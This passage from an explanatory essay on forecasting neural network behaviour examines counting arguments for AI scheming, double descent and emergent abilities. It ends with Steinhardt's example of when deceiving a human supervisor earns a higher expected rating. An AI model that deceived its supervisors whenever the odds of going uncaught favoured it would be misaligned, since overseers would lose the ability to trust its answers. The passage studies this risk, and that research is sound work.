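Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or weight settings that produce each function, not the functions themselves. Simple functions have many more such programs or settings than complex ones do.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a computer reads a long string of random bits as a program, and that 50 bits are enough to specify a straight line through the data. The remaining bits can be anything, so a fraction 2^(−50) of all strings produce the line. A program that memorizes the data has to list every training label, which might take 200 bits. It also needs, say, 1,000 bits to fix its arbitrary answers on new inputs. Each such program has a share of 2^(−1,200), and there are 2^1,000 of them, so their total share is

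2^1,000 × 2^(−1,200) = 2^(−200)

The line is 2^150 times as common as all the memorizing programs combined. There are a huge number of ways to be wrong on new inputs, but each of them needs extra bits, and this offsets their number. The parody no longer works, because solutions that generalize are the most common when counted this way.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, applied the same reasoning to goals and argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. Writing "the goal is" and leaving the rest to random bits takes a shorter specification than writing "the goal is helpfulness". The many possible goals again cancel out, leaving a comparison between the length of the machinery that all schemers share and the length of a specification of the intended behavior.

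Byrnes grants that the machinery for long-term planning and deception is complicated, so most networks lack it. But when people ask about very capable AI, they already assume that training has produced such abilities. The remaining difference is the goal, and an arbitrary goal takes less to specify than a particular one. But Byrnes also notes that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and a network has limited computation.

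One of the essay's two authors objected that giving more weight to shorter programs is a substantial assumption, not indifference, and saw no reason why results about abstract computers should apply to neural networks. Hubinger said he had used the formalism only to expose a mistake in the essay, not as the real reason for expecting deception.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of counting applies to networks in ordinary classification. The bound Zhang and Louis favor relies on such a count over random weights, and it correctly ranks datasets by difficulty. Nobody has measured a comparable quantity for goals. The corrected counting argument is therefore coherent, but its conclusion depends on two unknown lengths.

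*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to show that "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a random radius as the chord's midpoint, and 1/4 if one picks the midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, most possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce no legs, but evolution often produces legs.

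A commenter replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny part of almost any reasonable space of goals. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, but agreed that such counts are some evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the imagined sampling resembles real training.

Other critics questioned the analogy with overfitting. Some argued that networks generalize well today because researchers spent years finding methods and data that work, and that nobody has yet done the same to prevent scheming. This is partly right, but in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, networks predicted well even without explicit regularization. Carlsmith welcomed the essay but said it did not cover all the main arguments for scheming.

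A model can do well on new examples from the same source as its training data and still behave differently in situations that training did not cover. A scheming model would behave differently only in those situations, so low test error can't rule out scheming, whether before or after the error falls a second time.

Training can produce a goal that is neither the intended one nor a random pick from the many that fit the training. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

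Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a raw count of bad solutions is very weak evidence that training will find one. But their figure of 0.1% also needs evidence against scheming, and rebutting a bad argument for it doesn't provide any. They briefly offer some separately, such as networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do.

### Double descent as an edge case

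Jeffares and van der Schaar question whether double descent should influence expectations about practical systems. They classify it as an "edge case", a phenomenon that challenges intuition but is not prominent in real applications. They treat grokking the same way. It appears mostly in small, artificial datasets, becomes less extreme as datasets grow, and often looks less striking when loss is plotted instead of accuracy. Their view of grokking also weakens the inductive argument, since grokking is one of Steinhardt's four main examples.

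A forecaster who judged by the research literature would greatly overestimate how often practitioners encounter effects such as double descent. By June 2025, the papers that introduced double descent, grokking and the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which concerns small trainable networks inside large ones, had 7,272 citations in total. At each of three leading conferences in 2024, more than 100 accepted papers mentioned at least one of these ideas.

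Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying edge cases such as double descent. They distinguish narrow hypotheses, which explain one curve, from broad theories about how networks learn, and argue that edge cases are valuable for testing the broad theories. Double descent has already led researchers to reconsider the bias–variance tradeoff and the role of memorization. To make such tests more reliable, Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend practices such as registering predictions before an experiment.

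Double descent seems most useful to forecasters as a test of theories. A theory that claims to predict how networks behave as they grow should predict the peak in test error and the conditions that remove it. But whether double descent is an edge case depends on current practice, and developers who run short of new text may have to consider overfitting again when they choose a model's size.

### What a forecast has to specify

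Larger networks overfit in some settings and generalize better in others, so a forecast about them is too vague to test unless it specifies the four details that determine which will happen.

The effect of enlarging a network depends on what grows. Yang and colleagues found that widening an image classifier eventually reduced its variance, while deepening it slightly increased variance. Adding parameters alone also has a different effect from adding parameters and data together.

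A forecast also has to specify the training procedure. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, for example, the amount of weight decay determined whether the largest model beat a smaller one. A forecast of ability must also specify how people will use the model after training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that researchers can find simple techniques that greatly improve a model long after its training. One such technique, asking a model to reason step by step, made small models worse at several tasks and large ones better, so researchers who tested it only on small models would have had reason to abandon it.

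The third detail is the regime, which includes the ratio of parameters to examples, the amount of label noise, the number of passes through the data, and how far the forecast goes beyond measured sizes. A linear model with half as many features as examples and one with twice as many can have similar test errors, but adding features makes the first worse and the second better.

Finally, a forecast must name the quantity measured. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes how accuracy on many tasks rose sharply at a certain scale, although earlier scaling laws had not predicted it. Some of these jumps may come from the choice of measure. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that an answer counts only if every step is right, and that a model gets each step right independently with probability p. Its accuracy is then p^10:

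| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In the same models, accuracy on single steps would rise steadily, while the share of tasks finished would barely change at first and then rise rapidly. The agents that Pan and colleagues studied are a more serious case, because two measures of their performance moved in opposite directions.

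Specific abilities are harder to forecast than loss, and CSET describes past attempts as having had "decidedly mixed results". In a later post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt proposes two principles for forecasting them. The first is that an ability that would lower training loss is likely to appear eventually, even if current models show little of it. The second is that complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models and datasets grow. The first principle fits past cases such as arithmetic, which lowers loss because some of the training text contains it. But it can't be used to predict the size or loss at which an ability will appear, and Steinhardt acknowledges that the loss might stop falling before the ability appears or that other abilities might lower it instead.

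Steinhardt comes closer to a testable forecast with an example about deception, defined as misleading a human supervisor because this earns at least as much reward as doing the task. Suppose that supervisors rate answers from 1 to 7. An honest good answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that goes unnoticed gets 6.5, and one that the supervisor catches gets 1. If deception succeeds with probability q, it pays when

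6.5q + 1 × (1 − q) > 6

which requires q to be above about 91%. A model that maximized its expected rating would never deceive at a success rate of 90% and always would at 92%. In practice the success rate varies between questions, so deception would spread more gradually, but it could still rise quickly as models improve.

The threshold depends on the ratings as well as on the model's ability. If supervisors gave a caught deception a 4 instead of a 1, deceiving would raise the model's average rating at any success rate above 80%, so a less capable model would start to deceive.
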